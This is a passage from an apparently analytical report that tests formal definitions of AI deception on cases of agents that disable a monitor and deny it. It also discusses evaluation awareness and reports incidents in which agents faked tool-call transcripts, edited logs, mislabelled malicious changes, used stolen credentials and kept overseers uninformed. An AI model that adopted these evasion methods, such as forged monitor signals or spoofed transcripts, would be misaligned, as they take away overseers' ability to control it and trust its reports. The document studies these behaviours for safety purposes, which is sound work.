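Park and colleagues exclude ordinary confabulation from their definition of deception but include language models that repeat common misconceptions, on the grounds that these models are imitating text rather than pursuing the truth. Shkolnikov objects that a model may repeat a misconception only because the false wording was common in its training data, which is causally different from favouring a false statement because it will mislead someone. Shkolnikov considers the definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse for identifying the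 mechanism behind a reply, which is usually what an investigator of a denial episode wants to know.

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) sets a minimal condition for being *capable* of deception. The system must be able to behave in ways that cause false beliefs or prevent true ones, and the behaviour must occur because those false beliefs serve the system's goals. A system has a goal in this sense if attributing the goal helps explain or predict what the system does. Dung then compares capable systems along five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and situational awareness. Two agents could both be capable of deceiving an overseer, even if one does so crudely and rarely and the other tracks when it is being watched.

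*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines a statement as deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the relevant information and enough time to think. This covers true but misleading statements, such as a politician's remark that "some people" may pay higher taxes under a plan that will raise everyone's.

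Tarsney refers to what the addressee would endorse, instead of what is true or rational, to rule out paternalism. Under a standard based on rational belief, an AI system could hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects without counting as deceptive, if it did so to keep people believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. The conditions are only semi-ideal so that researchers can put people in them, or close to them, and see what they conclude. This makes the definition unusually easy to apply to an oversight-disabling episode. An investigator can give the overseer the complete log and an afternoon to read it, then compare the overseer's conclusion with what it believed after the agent's denial.

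### Honest mistakes and generalised beliefs

Because these definitions don't refer to what the speaker believes, they can treat honest mistakes as deception. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Mary, who believes it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong day. It is Monday. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, and he laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates being belittled by John, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday. This meets Tarsney's condition because she has moved John away from what he would believe with full information. It also meets Dung's because John's false belief serves her goal of not being mocked, and she acted for that reason.

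The machine counterpart is a language model that has wrongly learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks whether there is one, the model answers yes, and when the user asks for a source, it links to a forum post. Thormann argues that both definitions again apply if the model has the goal of satisfying users and convincing them serves that goal.

The causal-game definition gives the expected verdict on Mary if she would have kept the phone in her pocket had she known the phone was wrong. If she was annoyed enough to show it to John anyway, she does not count as believing that it is Tuesday. Similarly, the misinformed agent does not count as believing its own denial, because it would have denied disabling the monitor whatever it knew.

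These examples show that neither Tarsney's account nor Dung's is easy to turn into a definition of strategic deception, but Thormann does not present them as refutations. Tarsney defines deceptive statements and Dung defines a capacity. Dung also agrees that for systems with beliefs, the beliefs matter more than whether an error served a goal.

Thormann's alternative uses simplified versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q are states that together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. "Function" means that the states exist because a designer intended this role or because training or selection favoured it. The two states must also be separable, meaning the system could combine the same g-desire with a different g-belief, or the reverse, and behave differently. A thermostat has both states, because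 it responds to both the temperature it measures and the temperature someone has set. An animal's warning call that always triggers flight does not meet the definition, because it combines information and instruction in one fixed response.

On this account, an agent strategically deceives a target about a false proposition if:

1. its behaviour causes the target to g-believe the proposition, or stops the target from g-believing that it is false;
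2. the agent g-believes that the proposition is false;
3. the behaviour results from the agent's g-desire that the target have this g-belief, or lack the true one, together with its g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

This definition assumes less about the agent's mind than the traditional one, but it requires two things that the causal-game definition doesn't. The agent has to take the proposition to be false, so an agent that never checked the monitor and doesn't care cannot strategically deceive anyone about it. The agent also has to aim to influence what the target believes, while the causal-game definition only requires it to aim to influence what the target decides.

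Thormann thinks the evidence that language models have the necessary states is incomplete. In one cited experiment, a model told to lie answered honestly when its activations were replaced with those of a model told to be honest. In another, a probe could use a model's activations to identify what a character in a story believed. Nobody has yet shown that a model represents how its *own* answer will affect a listener's beliefs and uses this to choose the answer. Thormann suggests training a probe to detect when someone acquires a false belief, checking whether it responds at the end of a deceptive answer, and then disrupting the activations it relies on. If the model became worse at deceiving, that would be evidence that it had been using those activations.

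The main defence of behavioural definitions is that harm does not depend on inner states. Tarsney argues that a system able to persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous regardless of its inner states. An overseer that does not investigate a gap in the log misses the same events whether the agent lied or was mistaken.

Thormann accepts this but argues that strategic deception is a better sign of danger, because an agent that tracks what its listener believes can adapt when a falsehood stops working. Tarsney similarly allows that a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances. An overseer only needs to know that the denial is misleading to decide whether to check the log tonight, but it needs to know why the agent made the denial to decide what to repair. For example, a better status command would help if the agent was mistaken,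 but not if it knew the truth.

### Four denials compared

Suppose four agents have each stopped the monitor, and each falsely tells its overseer that it did not:

- *Knowing and useful:* the agent saw the monitor stop and wants the overseer to think it is untouched, so that the overseer will let it continue. The overseer believes the denial and continues.
- *Mistaken:* a faulty status command showed the monitor running. The agent would have admitted stopping it had it known, and would have reported what it saw whether or not this helped it. The overseer believes the denial.
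- *Habitual:* the agent saw the monitor stop but denies it because such denials earned reward in training from people who believed them. It would say the same to an overseer who had promised not to investigate. The overseer believes the denial.
- *Disbelieved:* the agent has the same knowledge and aim as in the first case, but this overseer always checks a second copy of the log, and investigates.

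Since Park and colleagues define deception as a pattern, we assume that each agent regularly answers this way. The regret theory requires a comparison, so we also assume that every overseer would have investigated if it had received no answer. Dung's condition concerns a capacity, so its row shows whether the agent uses that capacity in making the denial.

| Definition | Knowing and useful | Mistaken | Habitual | Disbelieved |
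|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three conditions in a causal game | deception | no, the agent believes its denial | no, the overseer's decision is not its reason | attempted deception |
| Thormann | strategic deception | no, the agent g-believes its denial | no, it has no g-desire about the overseer's belief | attempted strategic deception |
| Dung | yes | no, the denial does not occur because being believed helps | yes, being believed is what made the habit pay | no, it causes no false belief |
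| Park and colleagues | deception | no, the false belief is an accident | deception | no, it induces no false belief |
| Tarsney | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive | no, though it could be with a more trusting overseer |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | deceptive | deceptive | deceptive | neutral |

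## Modelling choices that change the verdict

An analyst can apply one definition of deception to the same denial and reach opposite verdicts by modelling the game differently. In the original denial game, an agent that always denies gains 2.9 on average and an honest agent gains 2.8. The honest agent would gain 3.0 if the overseer were certain to continue when the monitor is disabled. Each variant below changes that game or the people in it. The calculations apply the published definitions but do not come from the published papers.

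### What the agent gains

Suppose the agent gains 1 whenever it denies disabling the monitor, and the overseer's actions don't affect its gain. Always denying is then worth 1.0, while honesty is worth 0.9 because an honest agent gives up its gain in the one run in ten when the monitor is disabled. Honesty would still be worth 0.9 if the overseer were certain to continue, so the overseer's decision is not the agent's reason for denying. The agent therefore doesn't deceive the overseer, although its words and the overseer's mistake are the same as before.

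An agent could also gain 1 for denying and another 2 if the overseer continues. Always denying is then worth 3.0, and the analyst can guarantee either gain, or both, in the disabled case:

| Guaranteed when the monitor is disabled | Value of honesty | At least 3.0? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.7 | no |
| the agent's gain for denying | 2.8 | no |
| the overseer continues | 2.9 | no |
| both | 3.0 | yes |

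The agent has two reasons for denying, and it intends both outcomes. But this result requires a separate variable for each gain. If the analyst uses one variable for the agent's total gain, guaranteeing that total is enough to remove the agent's reason for denying. The overseer's decision isn't needed to explain the denial, so the agent no longer counts as intending it. Ward and colleagues' definition allows both models because it lets the analyst hold any variable fixed, including utilities.

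The two gains should be separate variables here. Kenton and colleagues advise analysts to use variables that they know how to measure and change, and an analyst could change one gain without the other. For example, the analyst could leave any reward for denying unchanged and promise the agent that the overseer will continue.

An agent's values are a fact about the agent, so the analyst has to find them out rather than choose them. In an experiment Kenton and colleagues describe, a variable is part of an agent's utility if the agent still adapts to changes in it after the experimenter has cut off all its further effects. For example, the experimenter could tell the agent that the overseer's decision will come too late to affect its task. If the agent still adjusts its reports to how the overseer reacts, it values the overseer's reaction for its own sake. If it stops, it only wanted to finish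 the task. An agent that gains only from denying would not have adjusted its reports even before being told.

This method is guaranteed to give the right answer only if agents choose optimally in every situation and know about each change. The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out "the task is finished", being allowed to continue will look like something the agent values for its own sake, rather than as a means to finishing the task. This particular omission is harmless, because the agent intends the overseer to let it continue in either case.

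### What the denial is compared with

The test of intention compares the agent's policy with a reference policy, which has so far been honesty. The table below uses the original payoffs but also lets the agent say nothing. The assumptions are that the overseer would continue after silence, because it thinks the monitor is 90 per cent likely to be untouched, and that a silent agent gains nothing for accuracy.

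| Reference policy | Expected gain | Gain if the overseer is certain to continue | Gain if the agent is also certain of its 1 for accuracy when the monitor is untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| report honestly | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| always admit | 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| always report the opposite | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| say nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Always denying earns 2.9, so a reference policy must reach 2.9 for the test to find any intention. If the analyst holds only the overseer's decision fixed, the honest policy passes and "always admit" fails by a wide margin. An agent that always admits reports falsely nine times in ten, and guaranteeing the overseer's decision doesn't make up for the lost accuracy.

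If accuracy has its own utility variable, the analyst can hold that fixed too, and every row reaches 2.9. But the rows still differ on whether the agent intends the overseer to continue when the monitor is disabled, which is the only case where the overseer can be deceived. Compared with "always admit", the agent intends the overseer to continue whether the monitor is disabled or untouched. Compared with always reporting the opposite, it intends this only when the monitor is untouched, because the opposite policy also produces a denial when the monitor is disabled. Compared with silence, it intends this in neither case, since the overseer would have continued anyway. So the agent deceives the overseer relative to the policies in the top two rows but not relative to those in the bottom two.

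Ward and colleagues' definition reduces this problem by using a set of reference policies that the agent could have followed, and any one of them is enough to establish intention. The honest policy belongs in the set whenever the agent knew the answer and was free to give it. Once it is included, adding silence or odder policies doesn't remove the verdict of deception. The choice of policies is fairly principled, because what the agent could have done is partly a matter of fact. An agent that had no access to the monitor's state could not have followed the honest policy, so the analyst should leave that policy out.

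The program by Sahbane and colleagues takes one reference policy at a time, so a poor choice can let a deceptive policy through. Suppose someone uses it as a shield during training and starts from "always admit", which never makes the overseer wrongly believe that the monitor is untouched. Training then produces "always deny", which earns more, and the shield compares the two. If the program holds only the overseer's decision fixed, it gets 2.1 against 2.9, finds no intention, and lets the agent adopt "always deny". It would have blocked that policy if the reference had been the honest policy.

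### An overseer who already knows

If the overseer can see the monitor's state, it investigates whenever the monitor is disabled, and the agent's denial can't give it a false belief about the monitor. The agent therefore doesn't deceive the overseer, but it may have tried to, depending on what it knew about the overseer.

If the agent thinks the overseer can't see the monitor, its subjective model is the original denial game. It still denies in order to be allowed to continue, so this is attempted deception. If the agent knows that the overseer can see the monitor, always denying is worth 2.7 and honesty is worth 2.8. The overseer's decision will be the same whatever the agent reports, so the agent can't intentionally cause it. An agent that denies anyway has some other reason, or none, so the denial isn't an attempt to deceive.

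An agent may also be unsure whether the overseer can see the monitor. Suppose that when the monitor is disabled, admitting this is worth 1 to the agent, while denying it is worth 2 if the overseer can't see the monitor and 0 if it can. Denying is then the better choice only if the agent thinks the overseer has less than a 50% chance of being able to see the monitor.

Whether the overseer has a false belief depends on the overseer's actual situation, while the agent's intention depends on the situation as the agent understood it. The definitions therefore require two models of the same episode, although they don't make the agent's understanding easier to discover.

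### Agents that suspect a test

Evaluators usually know whether the monitor is off in an episode they staged. An agent that is confident it is in a test therefore expects its real audience, the evaluators, to know the truth already, so by the calculation above it has little reason to deny anything in order to be allowed to continue.

Current models often consider this possibility. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The figure does not measure how likely the model thought this was. A model can raise the possibility of a test in nearly every run and still act as if the overseer were real.

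Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring how the suspicion of being tested affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this score, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. But cheema also complains that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Anyone analysing an agent's denial needs to know the direction, because suspicion could make the agent more honest or make it treat the whole exchange as a game.

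An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), shows how to apply the definition of belief here. In an environment built to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

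Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the added line, so in many of those runs it was probably not acting on a belief that it was in a behavioural test. Fable 5.1 behaved much the same with and without the line, so its cheating is weak evidence of what it believed. The definition also requires a line telling the model that it was *not* in a test, which the experiment lacks. The added line may also have reminded the model to behave well. The result came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

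What a model writes about being tested can also differ from the belief it acts on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) examines an evaluation in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. If it would have attacked whether or not the targets were simulated, then "the targets are simulated" was not a belief in the causal-game sense, and the reasoning looks more like an excuse. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An analyst should be just as careful with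 an agent that writes "this is probably a test" before a false denial.

A transcript that doesn't mention a test is also weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect one. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the AISI findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest problems it could solve this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model tested before it, the figure was about 6 minutes. Asking whether an overseer is real probably takes less thought than solving such problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they expected.

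Suspicion of a test can make a truthful answer deceptive. Suppose an agent would normally deny disabling a monitor, but admits it because it thinks evaluators are watching and will release only a candid model. The admission is true, but it leads the evaluators to believe that the agent makes such admissions in general, and they release it. If the agent knows that this belief is false, all three conditions for deception can hold for a proposition about its later behaviour. The analyst would have to add that proposition to the game, because checking only the admission against the log would not reveal the deception.

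### Disabling a monitor without saying anything

An agent that switches off a monitor and tells nobody can leave the overseer with a false belief that the agent didn't cause. The overseer may have thought all day that the monitor was running, and been right until the agent stopped it. Stopping the monitor made that belief false but didn't cause the overseer to hold it.

The three conditions don't depend on where the false belief came from. If the agent knows that it has stopped the monitor, the verdict depends on whether it intentionally caused the overseer's decision. The agent did not intentionally cause that decision if it had nothing to hide and the overseer would have continued whatever the agent did.

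The case is harder when the monitor would have reported something. Suppose the agent wants to copy a file that it isn't allowed to copy. It gains 1 from having the copy and 2 if the overseer lets it continue:

| What the agent does | What the overseer does | Agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the monitor on and doesn't copy | continues | 2 |
| leaves the monitor on and copies | gets an alert and investigates | 1 |
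| disables the monitor and copies | continues | 3 |

If the agent left the file alone, the overseer would continue anyway, so disabling the monitor and copying the file gains the agent only the file. Compared with copying the file openly, it gains the overseer's decision to continue. Copying openly would also be worth 3 if the overseer were certain to continue. The agent could have copied the file openly, so this policy belongs in the reference set, and the agent intentionally causes the overseer to continue.

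This verdict seems right, but the three conditions oddly imply that the agent deceives the overseer about whether the monitor is running. If the agent had copied the file openly, the overseer would still have believed that the monitor was running, and would have been correct. Only its belief about the file would have been different, because it would have learned of the copying from the alert. It is more natural to say that the agent deceived the overseer about the file by disabling the monitor.

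An analyst can often determine where a belief came from by looking at what it rested on. Some monitors send an "all is well" signal every minute. If an agent stops such a monitor and forges the signals, it causes the overseer's belief that the monitor is still running, because without the forgeries the overseer could notice that the signals had stopped. Other monitors send a message only when something goes wrong, so the overseer relies on their silence, which continues if an agent stops them. People have long disagreed about whether concealment of this kind causes a false belief or only allows one to persist, and a more detailed causal game won't resolve that disagreement.

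### An honest persuader

The odd result about the monitor arises because the three conditions don't connect the agent's intention to the overseer's false belief. The program by Sahbane and colleagues doesn't connect them either, so it could label an agent as deceptive when it has done nothing wrong.

Suppose the overseer is planning an investigation as a precaution. An agent that hasn't touched anything shows it an accurate estimate of the investigation's cost, and the overseer calls it off. Neither knows that the company's backup is corrupted, which happens one time in ten. If the overseer had known, it would have investigated despite the cost. The agent gains 2 if the overseer continues. Without the estimate, the overseer would investigate regardless of what it knew about the backup.

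Take the proposition "the backup is intact":

- *Intention:* Showing the estimate is worth 2.0 to the agent and keeping quiet is worth 0. If the overseer were certain to continue only when the backup is intact, keeping quiet would be worth 1.8. If it were certain to continue in both cases, keeping quiet would be worth 2.0. So the agent intentionally causes the overseer to continue in both cases.
- *The overseer's belief:* It continues, as it would if it saw that the backup was intact, and it would investigate if it saw that the backup was corrupted. It therefore believes that the backup is intact, which is false.
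- *The agent's belief:* Suppose the agent would have shown the same estimate whatever it learned about the backup. Its behaviour doesn't respond to the proposition, so it doesn't count as believing it.

All three conditions hold, so by this definition the agent has deceived the overseer about a backup that the agent may never have heard of. That verdict is clearly wrong. Michael at least told Gertrude that the bridge was safe, whereas this agent gave only accurate information about something else.

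Changing some details of the case changes the verdict, sometimes in ways that make the problem look worse. If the agent would have warned the overseer about a corrupted backup, it counts as believing that the backup is intact, so it reasonably doesn't count as deceptive under the definition. But it also doesn't count as deceptive if preparing the estimate lowers its payoff by 0.5, even though the work the estimate took shouldn't affect the verdict. Showing the estimate is then worth 1.5, and guaranteeing that the overseer continues in the intact case alone raises the value of keeping quiet to 1.8. If the analyst holds only the overseer's decision fixed, the corrupted case is therefore superfluous, and the agent doesn't intend the overseer to continue in that case.

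Going back to Carson's wording, which requires the agent to intentionally cause the false *belief*, doesn't fix this on its own, because belief in the causal-game definition depends on how the believer would act. Before seeing the estimate, the overseer would have investigated whatever the state of the backup, so it had no belief about the backup in this sense. The estimate made the overseer's decision depend on the backup, and so "caused" it to believe that the backup was intact.

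A better repair would add a variable for the overseer's confidence in the proposition, placed between the agent's action and the overseer's decision. Deception would then require the agent to intentionally cause that level of confidence. In the honest persuader's game, the overseer is 90 per cent confident in the backup with or without the estimate. No arrow runs from the estimate to this confidence, so the agent can't intend it. In the denial game, the overseer is 90 per cent confident that the monitor is untouched after a denial, but would have no confidence in this after an honest admission. If that confidence were certain to stay at 90 per cent, the overseer would continue even after an admission, and honesty would be worth 3.0. The agent therefore intends the overseer's confidence, and the denial still counts as deception.

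The repair also gives a more natural verdict on the copied file. The agent affects the overseer's confidence that nobody has copied anything, but not the overseer's confidence that the monitor is running. However, the analyst now has to measure the overseer's confidence, which the behavioural definition of belief was designed to avoid, although an investigator could ask a human overseer directly.

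Another possible repair, borrowed from the 2022 definition of an incentive to deceive, would count an agent as deceptive only if it would have no incentive to influence an overseer who could see whether the proposition was true. This would clear the honest persuader, because the estimate would still persuade an overseer who could see that the backup was intact. But it would also clear an agent that lied about the monitor and added an honest argument about costs, as long as that argument had some influence of its own.

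### The model and the character it plays

The analyst also has to decide who the signaller is. Language models often play characters, and a character can lie without the model trying to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues compare the model to an actor or novelist, who knowingly says false things to an audience that knows the statements are fictional.

Smith and colleagues' hardest example is a scenario used in several studies of deception. The prompt tells a model that it is Alpha, a trading bot at a firm. Alpha receives an insider tip, and if it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that then lies is deceiving its overseer or following what it takes to be an instruction to play a deceptive character.

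Both possibilities can be represented as causal games, but the games are different. Inside the story, Alpha is the signaller and the boss is the target, and all three conditions may hold. Outside the story, the model is the signaller and the target is the researcher who wrote the prompt. The researcher knows about the trade and has no false belief about it. If the model understands this, it isn't trying to deceive the researcher either.

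The game inside the story has a further problem if the researcher scripted the boss's part, because the boss would react the same way whatever Alpha told it. It wouldn't adapt to anything, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. It also can't have beliefs in the causal-game sense, because it makes no decisions that depend on them.

Some evidence suggests that models recognise such scenarios as contrived. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro various prompts and asked what job the writer of each most likely had. It commonly answered AI safety or machine learning researcher for prompts from the MASK benchmark, but seldom for prompts from real users. However, the question may itself trigger this recognition, so the answers don't show whether the model recognises a scenario as contrived while playing its part.

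Apparent deception can also come from following instructions too literally. In another experiment, a user tells the model that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a biological weapon, and asks for only a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues doubt that it intended to deceive the user, since it immediately told them what it had done. The wrong answer may have been a substitute for a refusal, which the instructions didn't seem to allow.

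Overseers should analyse the game outside the story, because it contains the people whose decisions have consequences. If a model playing Alpha stops a real monitor and tells a real operator that it didn't, the operator is a target whatever name the model is using. Role-play matters only in how it affected the model's understanding of the situation. If the model thought the operator was part of the fiction, its subjective model was wrong, and it may not have intended to influence any real decision. An overseer should still worry about a model that makes this mistake with access to real systems.

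### Training, software and groups of agents

Whether a system passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agents can depend on how much of the system the analyst includes. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the frozen policy generally isn't an agent but the policy together with its training process is.

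Language models complicate this because they can adapt to what they read. Suppose the overseer tells a model that from now on a denial will trigger an investigation and an admission won't. A model that starts admitting passes the test, at least for this kind of change. A habitual denier would keep denying and fail, although retraining it under the new rules might have removed the habit. So a denial could serve a purpose for the training process without serving one for the model that makes it.

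Kenton and colleagues reconsider the recommendation system whose reward depends on the clicks that a *model* of the user predicts. If the designers built the user model from past clicks, the way real users respond to recommendations still affects the reward, and through it the system's policy. The same graph is therefore safe or unsafe depending on where the user model came from, which the graph itself may not show. The same question applies to a language model that learns from predicted rather than actual ratings of its answers.

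The software around a model can also change who made a denial. Suppose the model writes that it stopped the monitor, and a separate program shortens this to "task completed, no changes to monitoring". If the program follows a fixed template, it doesn't adapt to anything, and the case is like the submarine's garbled message. If the program is another language model that has learned which summaries satisfy overseers, it may itself be an agent, and the analyst should test it separately.

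However, drawing the parts of a system separately can hide an incentive that the whole system has. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common training method where a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" picks the action that the critic rates highest. If the analyst treats only the critic as an agent, it appears to have no incentive to influence the world, because it gains only from accurate prediction. Yet the whole system is plainly trying to get reward, and treating the actor and critic as one agent reveals the incentive. When a coarse drawing shows an incentive that a finer one lacks, the analyst should suspect that the finer one has missed an agent.

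Groups of agents are the hardest case. Suppose one agent disables the monitor and a second agent, unaware of this, tells the overseer that nobody touched it. If we model the agents separately, the second has made an honest mistake and the first hasn't told the overseer anything, but if we model them as a single agent, that agent has disabled the monitor and denied it.

The denial game shows why it may matter what the first agent chose to tell the second. If the first agent never informs the second, the second always denies, and the first gets 2.9 under the original payoffs. Informing it would lead to honest reports and a payoff of 2.8, or 3.0 if the overseer were certain to continue in the disabled case. A first agent that withholds the information to get the higher payoff intentionally causes the overseer's decision by using the second agent's honesty. If the first agent had no way to contact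 the second, it didn't choose to withhold anything, and nobody intended to mislead the overseer.

There is no principled way yet to decide whether to treat a pair of agents as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges two agents into one when they share the same utility, even if one is a human and the other a robot assisting them. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it. Ward and colleagues define intention only for agents that make a single decision, and they leave agents that make several to future work. Their definition therefore doesn't cover a merged agent that disables a monitor in one place and reports on it in another, because that agent makes at least two decisions.

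## What documented episodes record, condition by condition

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and the attack grew out of their joint work. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

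Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Their findings, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), cover several acts, and the three conditions for deception give different results for each.

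The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in. Roughly a third of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without breaking in. But they thought the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag by the wrong route.

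### Faking a transcript for a check that nobody ran

To get past this check, some agents built tools to fake their own tool calls, so that a transcript would show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of faked calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Faking calls counts as disabling oversight because it weakens the record an overseer relies on.

These agents' knowledge and goals are unusually easy to establish. An agent that replaces a command knows that the command in the transcript did not run. The agents also state their purpose in their reasoning, and one proposed leaving a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about tampering always aimed to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling people.

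OpenAI had not set up any check of the transcripts, and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. In the agents' subjective model, a scorer's decision depended on the transcript, but the objective model contains no such decision. The scorer acquired no false belief, so this was at most attempted deception.

The fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests that don't count even as attempted deception. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" instead. The agent was testing whether the technique worked and was not yet passing off a false result as true. An agent that went on to submit a faked success would have been attempting deception.

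It is also debatable whether an automated scorer can be deceived. It would pass a run it classified as honest and fail one it didn't, which fits the test of belief. But a fixed program isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test.

Other agents edited logs on their own machines to try to delete the evidence that they had already seen their flags, although they usually realised that the scorer would probably use a different copy. One of them reasoned that deletion might help anyway. It could still intend to fool the scorer, just as the sniper who expects to miss can still intend to hit the target.

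Faked tool calls are a problem for analysts who rely on transcripts, because tool calls are usually the best evidence of what an agent did. The agents had to set up each fake with commands that appear in the transcript, so a careful reader can tell where the record stops being reliable. METR looked for subtler fakes and found none, but could not rule them out. The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that reasoning too.

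### False labels and a borrowed account

Agents deceived people most clearly in how they described malicious files. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as temporary diagnostics. Another described a malicious file as a metadata test.

These descriptions were false, and it is safe to infer that the agents knew this, because each had prepared the content it was describing. Why they gave false descriptions is less certain. METR judges from the wording that the first agent chose its labels to look innocuous. Its description also asked readers not to merge the change, so the decision it intended to cause was apparently to leave the submission alone rather than accept it.

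But coding agents write many short, bland descriptions, and this one might have come from habit. It would help to compare it with the same model's labels for harmless changes. If the model calls most of those temporary diagnostics, the label is weak evidence that it intended to hide anything. An analyst also can't tell from the agents' transcripts whether anyone at Hugging Face read the labels or acted differently because of them. Without that evidence, the analyst can find attempted deception at most.

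The reason is better documented in a third case, in which an agent with several stolen access tokens wanted permission to use a dataset. It chose one token because the account it belonged to looked more established, which made approval more likely. The false proposition is that the request came from the account's owner, and the agent knew it was false. If approval had been certain with any token, this one would have had no advantage. The agent's side of the definition is therefore satisfied, and only the belief of whoever handled the request is undocumented.

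The agents did not always take such opportunities. One agent found email credentials and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It first asked the other agents, and one replied that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). The agent that had found the credentials did not send the email.

METR's experience also shows that conclusions about a transcript depend heavily on who reads it. Most transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so AI agents did most of the analysis. The agent that wrote up the false diagnostics label didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second agent suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the submission and its author might have thought that the repository's owner had too. The investigators disagreed with both.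 The analysis agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

### What OpenAI didn't know

OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mahon would call this ignorance, but under the causal-game definition OpenAI probably had a false belief that the agents were keeping to their tasks. It let them run, as it would have if it had seen that this was true, and it would presumably have stopped them if it had seen the attack.

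Many of the agents knew they were not keeping to their tasks. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Whether they deceived OpenAI by saying nothing therefore depends on why they said nothing.

METR had its analysis agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
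|---|---|
| getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| obtaining shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main motive was understanding the scorer, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

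None of these motives involves keeping OpenAI uninformed. An analyst might object that the agents needed OpenAI not to step in, and so intended its ignorance as a means. We would then apply the same reasoning as for the copied file and compare the silent attack with one the agents reported to OpenAI. If OpenAI were certain to let them continue, reporting the attack would have served the agents just as well.

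But this argument holds only if the agents' subjective model included a choice between telling OpenAI and not telling it. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. For the rest, OpenAI's reaction doesn't seem to have been part of the decision. Their silence was a serious failure, but the evidence does not support calling it deception.

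### A false claim that both sides believed

Some agents persuaded others to act against their own interests by telling them something false. The group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's task. Recruiters looked for "poisoned" agents, the group's term for those that had already seen their flags by the wrong route. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that the results would save hundreds of others. The agent reasoned that its prospects were already poor and appears to have agreed.

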